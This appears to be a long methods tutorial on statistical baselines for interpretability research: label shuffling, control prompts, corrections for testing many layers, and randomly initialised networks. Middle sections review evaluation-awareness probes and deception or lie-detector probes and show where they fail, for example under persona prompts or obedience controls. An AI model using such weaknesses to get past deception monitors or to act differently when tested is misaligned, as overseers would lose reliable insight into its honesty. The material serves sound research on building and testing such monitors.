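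Qin and colleagues also scored held-out data. They wrote descriptions at five levels in eight subject areas, such as housing and education. They then built an axis from seven areas and projected the descriptions from the eighth onto it. Across two models and four token positions, the average rank correlation with the levels ranged from 0.887 to 1.000. This directly tests whether the axis generalises to new subjects, although all the descriptions follow the same template.

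### What to keep intact when shuffling

A shuffle is valid if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every labelling the shuffle can produce would be equally likely if the concept had no effect. This often rules out shuffling every text independently. The right shuffle depends on how the researcher assigned the labels.

If each text with the concept has a partner that differs only in the concept, the researcher should swap labels within pairs. Partners share a topic and much of their wording, so their activations are similar. Shuffling labels freely can put both partners in the same group, which adds variation between topics back into the null. If the activations of partners have a correlation of 0.8, free shuffling makes the null difference of means about 2.2 times as long as it should be. This can hide a real effect on the examples used to build the concept vector.

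When all the texts on a topic have the same label, the researcher should shuffle whole topics. Suppose there are 10 topics with 20 texts each, and texts on the same topic have a correlation of 0.3. Shuffling the texts one by one makes the null spread about 2.6 times too small, because it treats 200 related texts as independent. A difference between two sets of topics can look like strong evidence for a concept as a result. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each role's responses first, so they shuffled 75 roles rather than 90,000 responses.

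If both groups use several prompt templates, the researcher should shuffle labels within each template so that every shuffled group keeps the original mix. Averaging can also preserve this mix. Each of the 75 roles used the same five templates and 240 questions, so moving a role's average to another level moves the full mix with it.

Random labels can occur at different frequencies from real ones, which may change the score a model can get without learning anything about the texts. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *Prediction is not Explanation*. They predicted the properties of words from their BERT embeddings, using lists of properties that people had given for each word. In one list, 541 nouns have an average of 13 properties each, out of 2,526 possible properties. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's top ten guesses that are correct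 with the share of the word's properties that those guesses cover.

| Labels | F1, 541 nouns | F1, larger list of 4,436 words |
|---|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Random properties, same number per word | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Random numbers in every cell | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the nouns, the real labels score 25 times as high as the random numbers but only 2.5 times as high as the random properties. The random numbers fill every cell of a table that was almost entirely zeros, so that baseline removes much more than the link between words and properties.

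Keeping the number of properties per word the same is unlikely to explain the whole rise to 0.10. If each noun's properties were drawn uniformly at random from all 2,526, ten guesses would score only about 0.005 on held-out words. A score of 0.10 is more plausible if common properties stayed common after the shuffle, because a model could then score well by guessing them for every word. Giving each word another word's complete list would preserve how often each property occurs and which properties occur together.

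Herasimchyk and colleagues also shuffled only part of the labels. They kept each noun's other properties but replaced its categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit, a building and a musical instrument. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. So although the overall score beats both random baselines, it depends little on whether the categories are right, which a full shuffle cannot reveal.

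If the method for building the concept vector pairs examples after labelling them, the baseline must pair them again after shuffling the labels. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether image models represent a change such as two to three in a consistent direction in *Do vision models know that three is three?* Within one type of image, such as handwritten digits, they matched images of twos with images of threes to minimise the total distance between partners. They then took the difference within each pair and measured its cosine with the average of the other pairs' differences.

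Their baseline used random pairs from all the image types together, without matching. It therefore changed the label, the type of image and the matching all at once. Matching alone can raise the average cosine, even though no pair contributes to the direction that tests it. Writing Δᵢ for the difference within pair i, the dot products of each difference with the sum of the others add up to

‖ΣΔᵢ‖² − Σ‖Δᵢ‖²

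With meaningless labels and random pairing, these two terms are equal on average, so the expected total is zero. Matching shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, because the sum of the differences does not depend on the pairing, so the expected total becomes positive. If matching reduces the average squared distance by 30%, the average cosine is about 0.07 with 30 pairs and 0.04 with 100.

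The reported cosines are much larger than this. In one image classifier they averaged 0.45 for handwritten digits and 0.52 for clean and dirty rooms, so the finding that directions are consistent within an image type does not depend on the baseline. The significance tests are less reliable, because a cosine of 0.07 could count as significantly above a baseline near zero. A shuffled-label baseline would mix the twos and threes of one image type, split them into two random groups, and match those groups in the same way. The problem does not affect the tests across image types, where the direction comes from one type and the pairs from another.

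Even a shuffle that keeps all of this intact breaks every link between the labels and the texts, including links unrelated to the concept. In the social-role experiment, three of the five templates named the role's level in the prompt, so those words could contribute to the axis. Shuffling the levels removes the influence of both the words and the roles, so the permutation tests could not have shown that the ordering depends on more than the words. The words are unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the ordering was stable across the five templates.

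### When there are too few possible relabellings

Restricting the shuffle reduces the number of possible labellings, which sets a minimum p-value however many shuffles the researcher runs.

| Examples per group | Labellings if shuffled freely | Lowest p | Labellings if swapped within pairs | Lowest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 | 256 | 0.004 |
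| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 1,024 | 0.001 |

Some statistics do not change when the two groups swap all their labels, which doubles the smallest possible p-value. One of the 27 concepts that Liu and colleagues studied, the change from a pronoun to its possessive, has only four word pairs. Swapping the labels in every pair reverses both the concept direction and the classifier, so their alignment stays the same. This leaves only eight distinct cases, so no permutation test on this concept alone could give a p-value below 0.125.

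With so few labellings, a researcher can try them all and report the share that reach the observed value. These already include the true labelling, so there is no need to add one to the numerator and denominator. Drawing thousands of random shuffles instead would not give a smaller p-value, because with 16 possible labellings, about one shuffle in 16 would reproduce the true one, and p would settle at or above about 0.063.

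Averaging many observations into a few conditions has the same effect. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), models learn a task whose hidden rule sometimes reverses. The activations are averaged into eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, one of which corresponds to the hidden rule. If a researcher used these 35 splits as the null distribution, the smallest possible p-value for the rule would be 1/35, or about 0.029. The null would also include other splits that correspond to real features of the task, such as the response. Collecting more trials would make each average more precise but would not add any splits.

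Researchers can report smaller p-values than ranking alone allows by assuming a shape for the null distribution. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to four models' activations to make the models more or less willing to take risks, and compared the effects with those of eight random directions per model. Ranking an effect against eight random directions cannot give a p-value below 1/9. The researchers instead measured how far each effect was from the average random effect, and required a distance of about 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects.

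Their cut-off, 3.499, is exceeded 0.5% of the time by a t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. This distribution allows for the error in a standard deviation estimated from eight values, but it assumes that the effects of random directions are normally distributed, which eight values can hardly confirm. The assumption makes little difference for the vectors they built from the models' own choices, which changed behavior by a median of 42.1 standard deviations. It matters more for the vectors built from task instructions, where the median was 6.2 and the 95% interval started at 3.4.

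### Random example sets and control tasks

The idea of building a vector from meaningless groups predates its use in language models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced TCAV, a method for testing whether an image classifier uses a concept such as stripes. The method trains a linear classifier to separate activations for striped images from those for random images, and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along this vector raises the network's output for that class.

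"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" points out that a random set of images also yields a vector, so a score from a single vector may mean nothing. To check this, it repeats the training with many random sets and tests whether the average score differs from 0.5. Every repetition uses the same concept images, such as photos of stripes, so the scores are not independent. A t-test that treats them as independent gives ever smaller p-values as the number of repetitions grows, even if a peculiarity of those images produced the result. In a permutation test, more shuffles of the labels only make the p-value more precise.

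Training a vector to separate one random set from another gives a direct null for TCAV. The sham directions that Vo and colleagues built from neutral prompts use the same idea. Researchers can reuse random sets for many concepts, but these sets come from a different pool than the concept examples. If the striped images are all close-ups of fabric and the random images are ordinary photographs, the striped set differs from a random set in subject and framing as well as in stripes, and a null built from two random sets doesn't include those extra differences. Shuffling labels within the original examples avoids this problem because the null vectors are trained on the same images as the concept vector.

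*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses random labels for a different purpose. It tests whether a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, reads out something the model represents or learns the task by itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, "dog" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. A probe can perform well on new sentences only by memorising each word's label.

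Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on real tags and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of 10 points, while one with 94% and 60% has a selectivity of 34 points. The less accurate probe gives better evidence that the tags come from the model's representation. In ELMo, probes on the second layer had higher selectivity than probes on the first, although their accuracy was slightly lower.

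An ordinary shuffle would not detect this kind of memorisation because it gives different occurrences of a word different labels, leaving nothing to memorise. A difference of means can also memorise word labels, though less than a flexible classifier can. If activations depend mainly on the word at the chosen position, the formula for examples used to build the vector applies, with n as the number of distinct words per group. With 100 words per group and 50 effective dimensions, random word labels give a d′ of about 1 and an AUROC of about 0.76, even on sentences not used to build the vector. To remove this advantage, the held-out texts need new words as well as new sentences.

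## Control prompts that separate the concept from wording and format

Baselines that use random directions, unrelated concepts or shuffled labels leave the texts unchanged, so they may not reveal that a vector separates two sets of prompts by something other than the concept. Suppose every text about fear contains the word "afraid" and none of the other texts does. A vector for that word will separate the two sets better than random directions, vectors for bread and algorithms, or vectors built from shuffled labels. It will also work on held-out texts, because those about fear contain the word too. Differences in tone, length or prompt template can cause the same problem. To rule these out, researchers have to change the text and score the resulting control prompts.

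### Six kinds of control prompt

The table shows controls for a fear vector and the test sentence "I heard footsteps behind me and I was afraid."

| Control | Example | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | "The library opens at nine on weekdays." | Any text scores this high at this layer |
| Word mentioned without the state | "The word 'afraid' has six letters." | The score follows the word |
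| State negated | "I heard footsteps behind me and I was not afraid." | The score follows the topic, whether or not anyone feels fear |
| Same format, other content | "I heard music behind me and I was delighted." | The score follows the sentence pattern or the first-person voice |
| Same content, another format | "Q: How did the footsteps make the speaker feel? A: Afraid." | The score follows the narrative style |
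| Scrambled text | "afraid behind I footsteps and was me heard I" | The score depends on which words occur, not on how they combine |

The score should stay high when the format changes but the fear remains, and it should drop with the other controls. Neutral text rules out the fewest alternative explanations because it differs from the test sentence in words, topic and format.

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* added concept vectors to the activations of 14 open models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. As a control, it asked unrelated questions in the same yes/no format, such as "Is the Earth flat?". The vectors made "yes" more likely for both kinds of question. On average, the two shifts differed by 0.013 (95% interval −0.138 to 0.163), although individual models showed large differences in both directions. This experiment measured answers, not projection scores,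 but the same control works for both.

Scrambling makes a text strange, which may itself change the activations, so scrambled fear texts should be compared with scrambled neutral texts. A classifier trained on how often each word appears is a simpler check, because it ignores word order. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained one on 400 prompts that researchers use to test for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone reached 0.595. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which selected its probes on the same prompts, compared them with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. Length separates these prompts poorly, so a probe can outperform a length classifier and still depend on vocabulary.

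### Evaluation probes that follow the benchmark format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format by crossing it with context. Test questions usually come in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, while real users usually write freely. Devbunova added the two missing combinations by having a language model rewrite real user queries as benchmark questions and by using opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test as conversational evaluation prompts.

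Devbunova then trained linear classifiers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set for the standard classifier contained only benchmark questions and free-form user queries, 1,076 of each, matched in length. The training set for the paired classifier contained all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that each classifier labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

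| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation prompts | User queries | User queries in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard classifier's labels followed the format of the prompt in all four columns. The classifier labelled almost none of the user queries as evaluation after they were rewritten in formal academic language, so tone does not explain its errors. The results were similar at the other layers.

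Devbunova concludes that the paired classifier learned the context. The evidence for this is weaker, because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any assignment of two labels to four well-separated groups, so it may have learned to recognise the sources instead. Training it on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and user queries in one class and the remaining two sources in the other, would help test this. If accuracy were also about 95%, the original result would be little evidence that the classifier had learned the context. Neither classifier labelled any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as evaluation, although both are safety benchmarks, which also suggests that the paired classifier had not learned a general notion of being tested.

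Heidari and colleagues built their vector from prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator, instead of contrasting benchmarks with chats. Differences between benchmark and chat formats in the prompts used to build the vector therefore cannot explain why it separated user prompts from benchmark prompts. But the test prompts differed in format, and a direction for "evaluator" may overlap with one for exam questions.

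### Deception probes that follow falsehood or obedience

Negation was an early test of this kind for truth probes, which predict whether a statement is true. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" might learn only which names belong together. "Paris is not in Spain" tests for this because it is true even though the names do not belong together. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned behavior in language models, cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann as evidence that probes can fail under changes such as negation.

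*Position* also tested two deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on responses that deceived nobody. These included lies the model recited from a script while playing an actor, sarcastic remarks, and answers in a "wrong answers only" game. Both probes labelled between 87% and 100% of these three kinds of response as deceptive, but fewer than 36% of translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines.

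The lower rate for translation and paraphrase may result from averaging the score over all the tokens in a response, since the published examples include extra sentences explaining the result, which may dilute the score. The lower rate therefore does not show that the probes distinguish these harmless tasks from deception. The sarcastic and game responses are weak controls for a different reason, which is that they contain false statements. They show that the probes do not isolate an intent to deceive, but a probe for falsehood should flag them.

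von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, kept the prompt the same for true and false answers. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a persona such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could detect every falsehood from the prompt alone. They then put both answers after the persona prompt.

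Another control tested whether probes detected obedience to instructions instead of truth. In one item, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
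|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, including negated ones, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus questions where obeying means answering wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

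An AUROC of 0.032 means that the probe scored the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of comparisons. This probe had passed the persona control with almost no change in performance, and the training data for the probe in the first row included negated statements. Passing one control is therefore weak evidence that a probe will pass the others.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row. Its perfect score in the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training data broke the link between truth and obedience. Its 0.976 under the persona prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

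### Putting identical text after every social role

Wording could also explain the social-role axis of Qin and colleagues. Their original scores came from answers the model wrote in each role, and a World Bank president is likely to use more institutional vocabulary than a worried parent. When they controlled for vocabulary with word lists, the remaining relation to social scale was not significant (partial correlation 0.044, p = 0.23).

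Qin and colleagues therefore removed the differences in the answers. For each question, they took the answer the model gave without a role, cut it off at 256 tokens, and placed it after every role prompt. The model processed this text without generating anything. All 75 roles thus had the same continuation for each question. With 48 questions and five prompt templates, this made 18,000 inputs per model. They then rebuilt the axis from the average activations over the continuation. The rank correlation between the roles' scores and their levels was 0.934 in Qwen3-8B and 0.964 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

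Differences in the answers cannot explain this ordering. The role can affect these activations only through attention to the earlier prompt. However, the model may carry forward the prompt's vocabulary as well as its meaning. The result also does not show that the original axis orders the continuations, because the axis can change with token position. In Qwen, the axis at the end of the role prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.160 with the original axis.

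A second dataset separated scale from affect (emotional tone) and formality. It crossed eight subject areas, five levels, neutral or concerned tone, and ordinary or formal language, which gives 160 role descriptions. Each came with the same 24 questions, for 3,840 observations per model and token position. Qin and colleagues built the axis from the neutral, ordinary-language descriptions in seven areas, scored the eighth, and fitted this regression:

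score = β₀ + βₛz + βₐA + β_fF + βₛₐzA + β_sf zF + subject area + error

Here z is the level, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A is 1 for a concerned tone and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 for formal language and 0 otherwise. The partial R² for scale is the fraction by which adding the three terms containing z reduces the regression's squared error.

| Position | Rank correlation, 75 roles (Qwen / Llama) | Rank correlation, held-out areas (Qwen / Llama) | Partial R² for scale (Qwen / Llama) |
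|---|---|---|---|
| End of role prompt | 0.965 / 0.940 | 0.987 / 0.887 | 0.937 / 0.743 |
| End of question | 0.943 / 0.954 | 0.987 / 1.000 | 0.553 / 0.381 |
| Just before the answer | 0.958 / 0.932 | 0.950 / 0.987 | 0.864 / 0.714 |
| Identical continuation | 0.934 / 0.964 | 0.925 / 1.000 | 0.036 / 0.153 |

At the continuation, the ordering remains but the partial R² drops sharply, because the rank correlations compare averages over many questions while the partial R² describes individual observations. Every level gets the same questions and continuations, so a text that raises all the scores does not change the order of the averages. The regression behind the partial R² has no term for the question, so differences between continuations count as unexplained variation.

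In the published coefficients for Qwen, each level adds about 0.69 to the score during a neutral continuation, while the residual standard deviation is about 4.6. If the residuals are normally distributed, a level 5 observation scores higher than a level 1 observation with a different question only about two thirds of the time, even though the average scores by level can be in nearly perfect order.

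Part of the fall in partial R² comes from the design. The role prompt precedes the question, and activations in these models depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the role prompt's activation does not vary across the 24 questions. But the effect of scale also shrinks. In Llama, βₛ falls from 0.700 at the role prompt to 0.253 during the continuation, while the residual standard deviation rises only from about 0.41 to 0.48. In Qwen, βₛ falls from 3.144 to 0.979, and the residual standard deviation rises from about 0.67 to 4.6.

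### Analysing paired differences

When each test prompt has its own control, the researcher should subtract the two scores at the same layer, using the same vector and token rule:

Dᵢ = score of test prompt i − score of control prompt i

The average of D, the difference between the two scores in a pair, estimates the effect. Its standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. The subtraction removes the shared mean and anything else the two prompts have in common. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.8, D has a standard deviation of about 2.5, compared with 5.7 for unrelated prompts. A paired design then needs a fifth as many prompts for the same precision.

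Tokens in the same text share its topic and style, so they are not independent observations. Suppose 40 pairs of texts have an average score difference of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 3 between pairs. The standard error is 0.47 and the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 1.8, so the effect may be zero. If each text has 100 tokens and the token scores have a standard deviation of 6, treating tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.13, and the same difference appears to be six standard errors from zero.

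Repeated questions can cause the same error. Qin and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in βₛ by resampling 192 combinations of subject area and question. But at the role prompt, the 24 questions for each area produce identical activations, so there are only eight independent groups. The reported interval for Qwen, 3.117 to 3.172, should be about five times as wide, though the effect would still be far from zero.

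Prompt templates also need to vary. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of announcing ordinary use, then wrapped the same task text in all 36 combinations. Vectors from the same combination but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.375 for vectors from different combinations. A single task was enough to recover a combination's vector almost exactly, so adding tasks made the result more precise but no less dependent on the wording.

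The wording changed the conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the separation score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the combination. Four models is a small sample, but the correlation also ranged from negative to positive in two other model families. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine combinations if the true differences between models are as large as published scores imply.

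For paired differences with k templates and n items, each used with every template, the variance of the average is

σ²(template)/k + σ²(item)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)

If the variance is 1 for templates, 4 for items and 9 for the residual of each template-item pair, one template with 1,000 items gives a standard error of about 1.0. Ten templates with 20 items give about 0.59 with a fifth as many pairs. To estimate this uncertainty from data, the researcher should resample whole templates as well as items.

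### When the control contains the concept

A control prompt that more closely matches the concept prompt rules out more alternative explanations, but subtracting its score may also remove part of the concept's signal. "I was not afraid" still refers to fear, and a model may represent fear to process the sentence. Similarly, the instruction not to think about a word often left that word's score slightly above baseline. Suppose the fear sentence scores 6 points above neutral text and its negated version scores 4 points above it. The 2-point difference may understate how strongly the vector represents fear, because the other 4 points may come from the topic, the word "afraid" or a representation of fear itself. The negated control cannot distinguish between these sources.

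The same problem affects Devbunova's rewritten user queries. A multiple-choice question with four options is usually a test question, so a model that recognises tests has good reason to treat it as one. The 94.5% is an error rate if "evaluation" refers to where the prompt came from, but not if it refers to what a reader would infer from the text, because the format is legitimate evidence for that inference. The result still rules out using the standard classifier to identify a prompt's purpose regardless of its format.

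Formality also overlaps with social scale. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the formal condition asked for "policy-style language", while the level 5 description referred to a national authority coordinating policy. Formal language raised Qwen's score at the role prompt by 3.9 points, as much as moving up about 1.8 levels. Treating formality purely as a confounder may remove part of what distinguishes a minister from a parent, but ignoring it would attribute an effect of style to scale. The experiment's word-list control has the same weakness, because a text conveys institutional scale partly through institutional vocabulary.

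The right control sometimes depends on how the researcher defines the concept. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. If lying instead means contradicting the persona's own beliefs, the same answer is honest, and a probe that gives it a high truth score is correct.

Researchers can write down which difference their claim depends on before choosing controls, then report the difference from each control separately. People who don't know the scores or intended labels can also check whether a control still contains the concept. Qin and colleagues had five such raters assign 75 roles to levels based on the roles' descriptions, and all five agreed on 73% of the roles. The same procedure would work for control prompts if raters judged how strongly each prompt expresses the concept.

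## Testing many layers at once

The baselines so far give a null distribution for one score at one layer. Researchers often compute the score at every layer, at several token positions and with more than one method of constructing the concept vector, then report the best result. The best of many scores tends to be high even if the labels are meaningless, so it needs its own null distribution.

### How a search produces high scores

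Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers at the 5% level and the concept is absent from all of them. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

Layers are not independent, because the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next and every layer processes the same texts. The true false positive rate therefore lies between 5%, the rate if all 32 layers always gave the same result, and 81%, the rate if they were independent. If the layers behaved like eight independent blocks of four identical layers, for example, it would be 34%.

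Testing multiple token positions and recipes multiplies the number of tests. With 32 layers, four positions and three recipes, there are 384 tests. If there are no real effects, a 5% threshold will produce about 19 false positives on average, however strongly the tests are correlated.

Searching across layers also raises the highest score in the layer profile. With 50 held-out texts per group, AUROC at a single layer has a standard deviation of 0.058 when labels are random, so only about 5% of random labellings exceed 0.60. Across 32 independent layers, the highest AUROC averages 0.62 and exceeds 0.67 in 5% of searches.

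### The maximum-statistic test

The maximum-statistic test repeats the whole search on shuffled labels.

1. Compute the statistic at every layer with the true labels and record the highest value.
2. Shuffle the labels once. Rebuild the concept vector at every layer from these same shuffled labels and recompute the whole layer profile.
3. Keep only the highest value in that profile.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then compute the p-value with the usual formula for shuffled labels, counting the shuffled maxima that are at least as large as the observed one.

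For each shuffle, the researcher takes the maximum score across all layers. If the researcher also searched token positions or recipes, the maximum must cover those too. The 95th percentile of these maxima is a single threshold for all layers, and the researcher can report every layer whose score exceeds it.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the correlation between them. *GLOW* (2026), a method for analysing brain images, likewise applies each permutation to every location in the brain. Shuffling each layer separately would remove the correlation, which would raise the null maxima and make the test too strict.

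The statistic must also have a similar scale at every layer. If chance gaps between group means have a standard deviation of 0.1 at layer 5 and 5 at layer 30, almost every shuffled maximum will come from the late layers, and the test will miss a clear effect at layer 5. Using d′ or AUROC avoids this. But standardising can inflate chance differences when some candidates barely vary. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched for the feature that differed most between two groups, and used the raw difference because z-scores were larger under random labels than under the real ones. The observed maximum was 31.55, while the maxima from 200 shuffles averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55.

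The test takes little compute when the direction is a difference of means. The researcher computes the dot products between the activations of the building texts and those of the held-out texts once per layer, and each shuffle changes only the weights on the building texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for linear probes and estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

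Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the maximum-statistic test to the 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units of attention within each layer, in the 32-layer open model Mistral-7B. Robbani compared demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, by correlating the distances between their activations at each head with the distances between their real survey answers. When Robbani shuffled the groups, the 95th percentile of the highest correlation across all heads was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on which pair of attributes defined the groups. Finding one head with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable after searching this many. The highest correlations in the unshuffled data ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and passed the test for all six attribute pairs.

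A second experiment shows how much searching across layers can weaken the evidence. For 12 pairs of groups per attribute pair, Robbani copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about the other, at each layer in turn, and measured whether the model's answers moved towards the first group's real answers. If copying has no effect, each pair's result is equally likely to be positive or negative, so Robbani reversed the signs in all 4,096 possible ways and kept the highest value across layers each time.

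For groups defined by race and political ideology, the strongest effect was at layer 11, with a p-value of 0.066 after correcting for the search across layers. If layer 11 is the only layer tested, the p-value is 0.0020. Robbani could use the smaller value because the earlier correlation analysis had singled out that layer. Searching 32 independent layers would raise 0.0020 to about 0.062, so correlation between layers barely reduced the correction needed here. Treating the 240 questions as independent, instead of the 12 pairs, would have given a misleading p-value of 0.0005 even with the maximum-statistic test.

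### Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg and separate data

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 32 layers must reach p ≤ 0.0016. It works for any correlation between layers because the chance of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) allows the 5% to be divided unequally, with a different weight for each layer, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. A researcher who expects an effect at layer 20 could allot half of the 5% to that layer and split the rest among the others.

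Bonferroni is too strict when layers are strongly correlated. In the example of eight identical blocks, its overall false positive rate is about 1.2%, below the 5% allowed. It also requires at least 639 shuffles for any layer to reach 0.0016, whereas the maximum-statistic test can reach 0.05 with 19.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false positives among the layers that pass. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

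p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The k layers with the smallest p-values then pass. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses this correction for tests across layers. It suits a claim that most layers in a set carry a signal, but it gives weaker support for a claim about any one of them. Suppose 24 of 32 layers have strong effects and eight have none. The cut-off for the next layer is 0.05 × 25/32, or 0.039. If the eight layers are independent, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one of them passes. If that layer is near the start of the network, the researcher will report that the concept appears earlier than it does.

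A researcher can also choose the layer on one set of texts and test only that layer on another set, at the ordinary 5% level. This also gives a fair estimate of the effect's size, which the maximum-statistic test does not, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high even when the effect is real. When Robbani chose heads on part of the data and scored them on the rest, the correlation for age and political party fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

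Splitting the data leaves fewer texts for each step, and the chosen layer may change with the split. If texts with the same topic or template are related, the two sets also need different topics or templates. Choosing a single summary measure in advance, such as the average AUROC over all layers, also avoids the search. This works well for an effect spread over many layers but can miss one confined to a few.

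### The dead salmon experiment

In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found locations in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with BERT, an early language model, with all its trained weights replaced by random ones. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. At each layer, they found the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive or negative. This gave a grid of correlations, with one cell per layer and component.

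Some cells reached p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to reach that threshold, even though the component then explains just over 1% of the variance in the labels. The experimenters deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect these weak correlations to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

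They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on sentences outside its training set. Even with random weights, a network gives each word a consistent embedding, so sentences containing "terrible" differ systematically from sentences containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn this difference. The accuracy therefore need not be due to chance from searching many cells. The probe can detect real information about the text even though the network has not computed the sentiment.

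*The Dead Salmons* therefore treats the grid as the easy case, because correcting for multiple comparisons solves it. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. To identify them, the paper proposes randomizing the network's weights, extracting new activations, training a new probe and recording its accuracy. After many repetitions, the same formula gives the p-value, now counting the random networks whose probes are at least as accurate as the trained network's.

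The experimenters applied this test to three tasks, with 100 random networks each.

| Task | Model and data | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences | All layers are far better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
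| Locations of places | Pythia-160m, place names | Even the embeddings are far better than guessing | The final layers are better |

For sentiment, the advantage over random networks tended to grow in the later layers, so the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that training contributed nothing. The part-of-speech result does not show that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of that information is in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so a probe can read it whether or not the layers were trained.

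For places, the experimenters kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, the probe still explained about 38%. In its final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, measured by the spread of their results. This is strong evidence that training helped, but it does not mean the improvement was large, because the random networks shared the same embeddings and texts and their results may have differed very little.

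The formula gives a p-value for a single result, so testing many layers still requires a correction. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers. A researcher can instead convert each layer's result to a z-score relative to the random networks, then compare the highest z-score across layers with each random network's own highest z-score, computed relative to the other random networks.

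### Randomly initialised networks as a baseline

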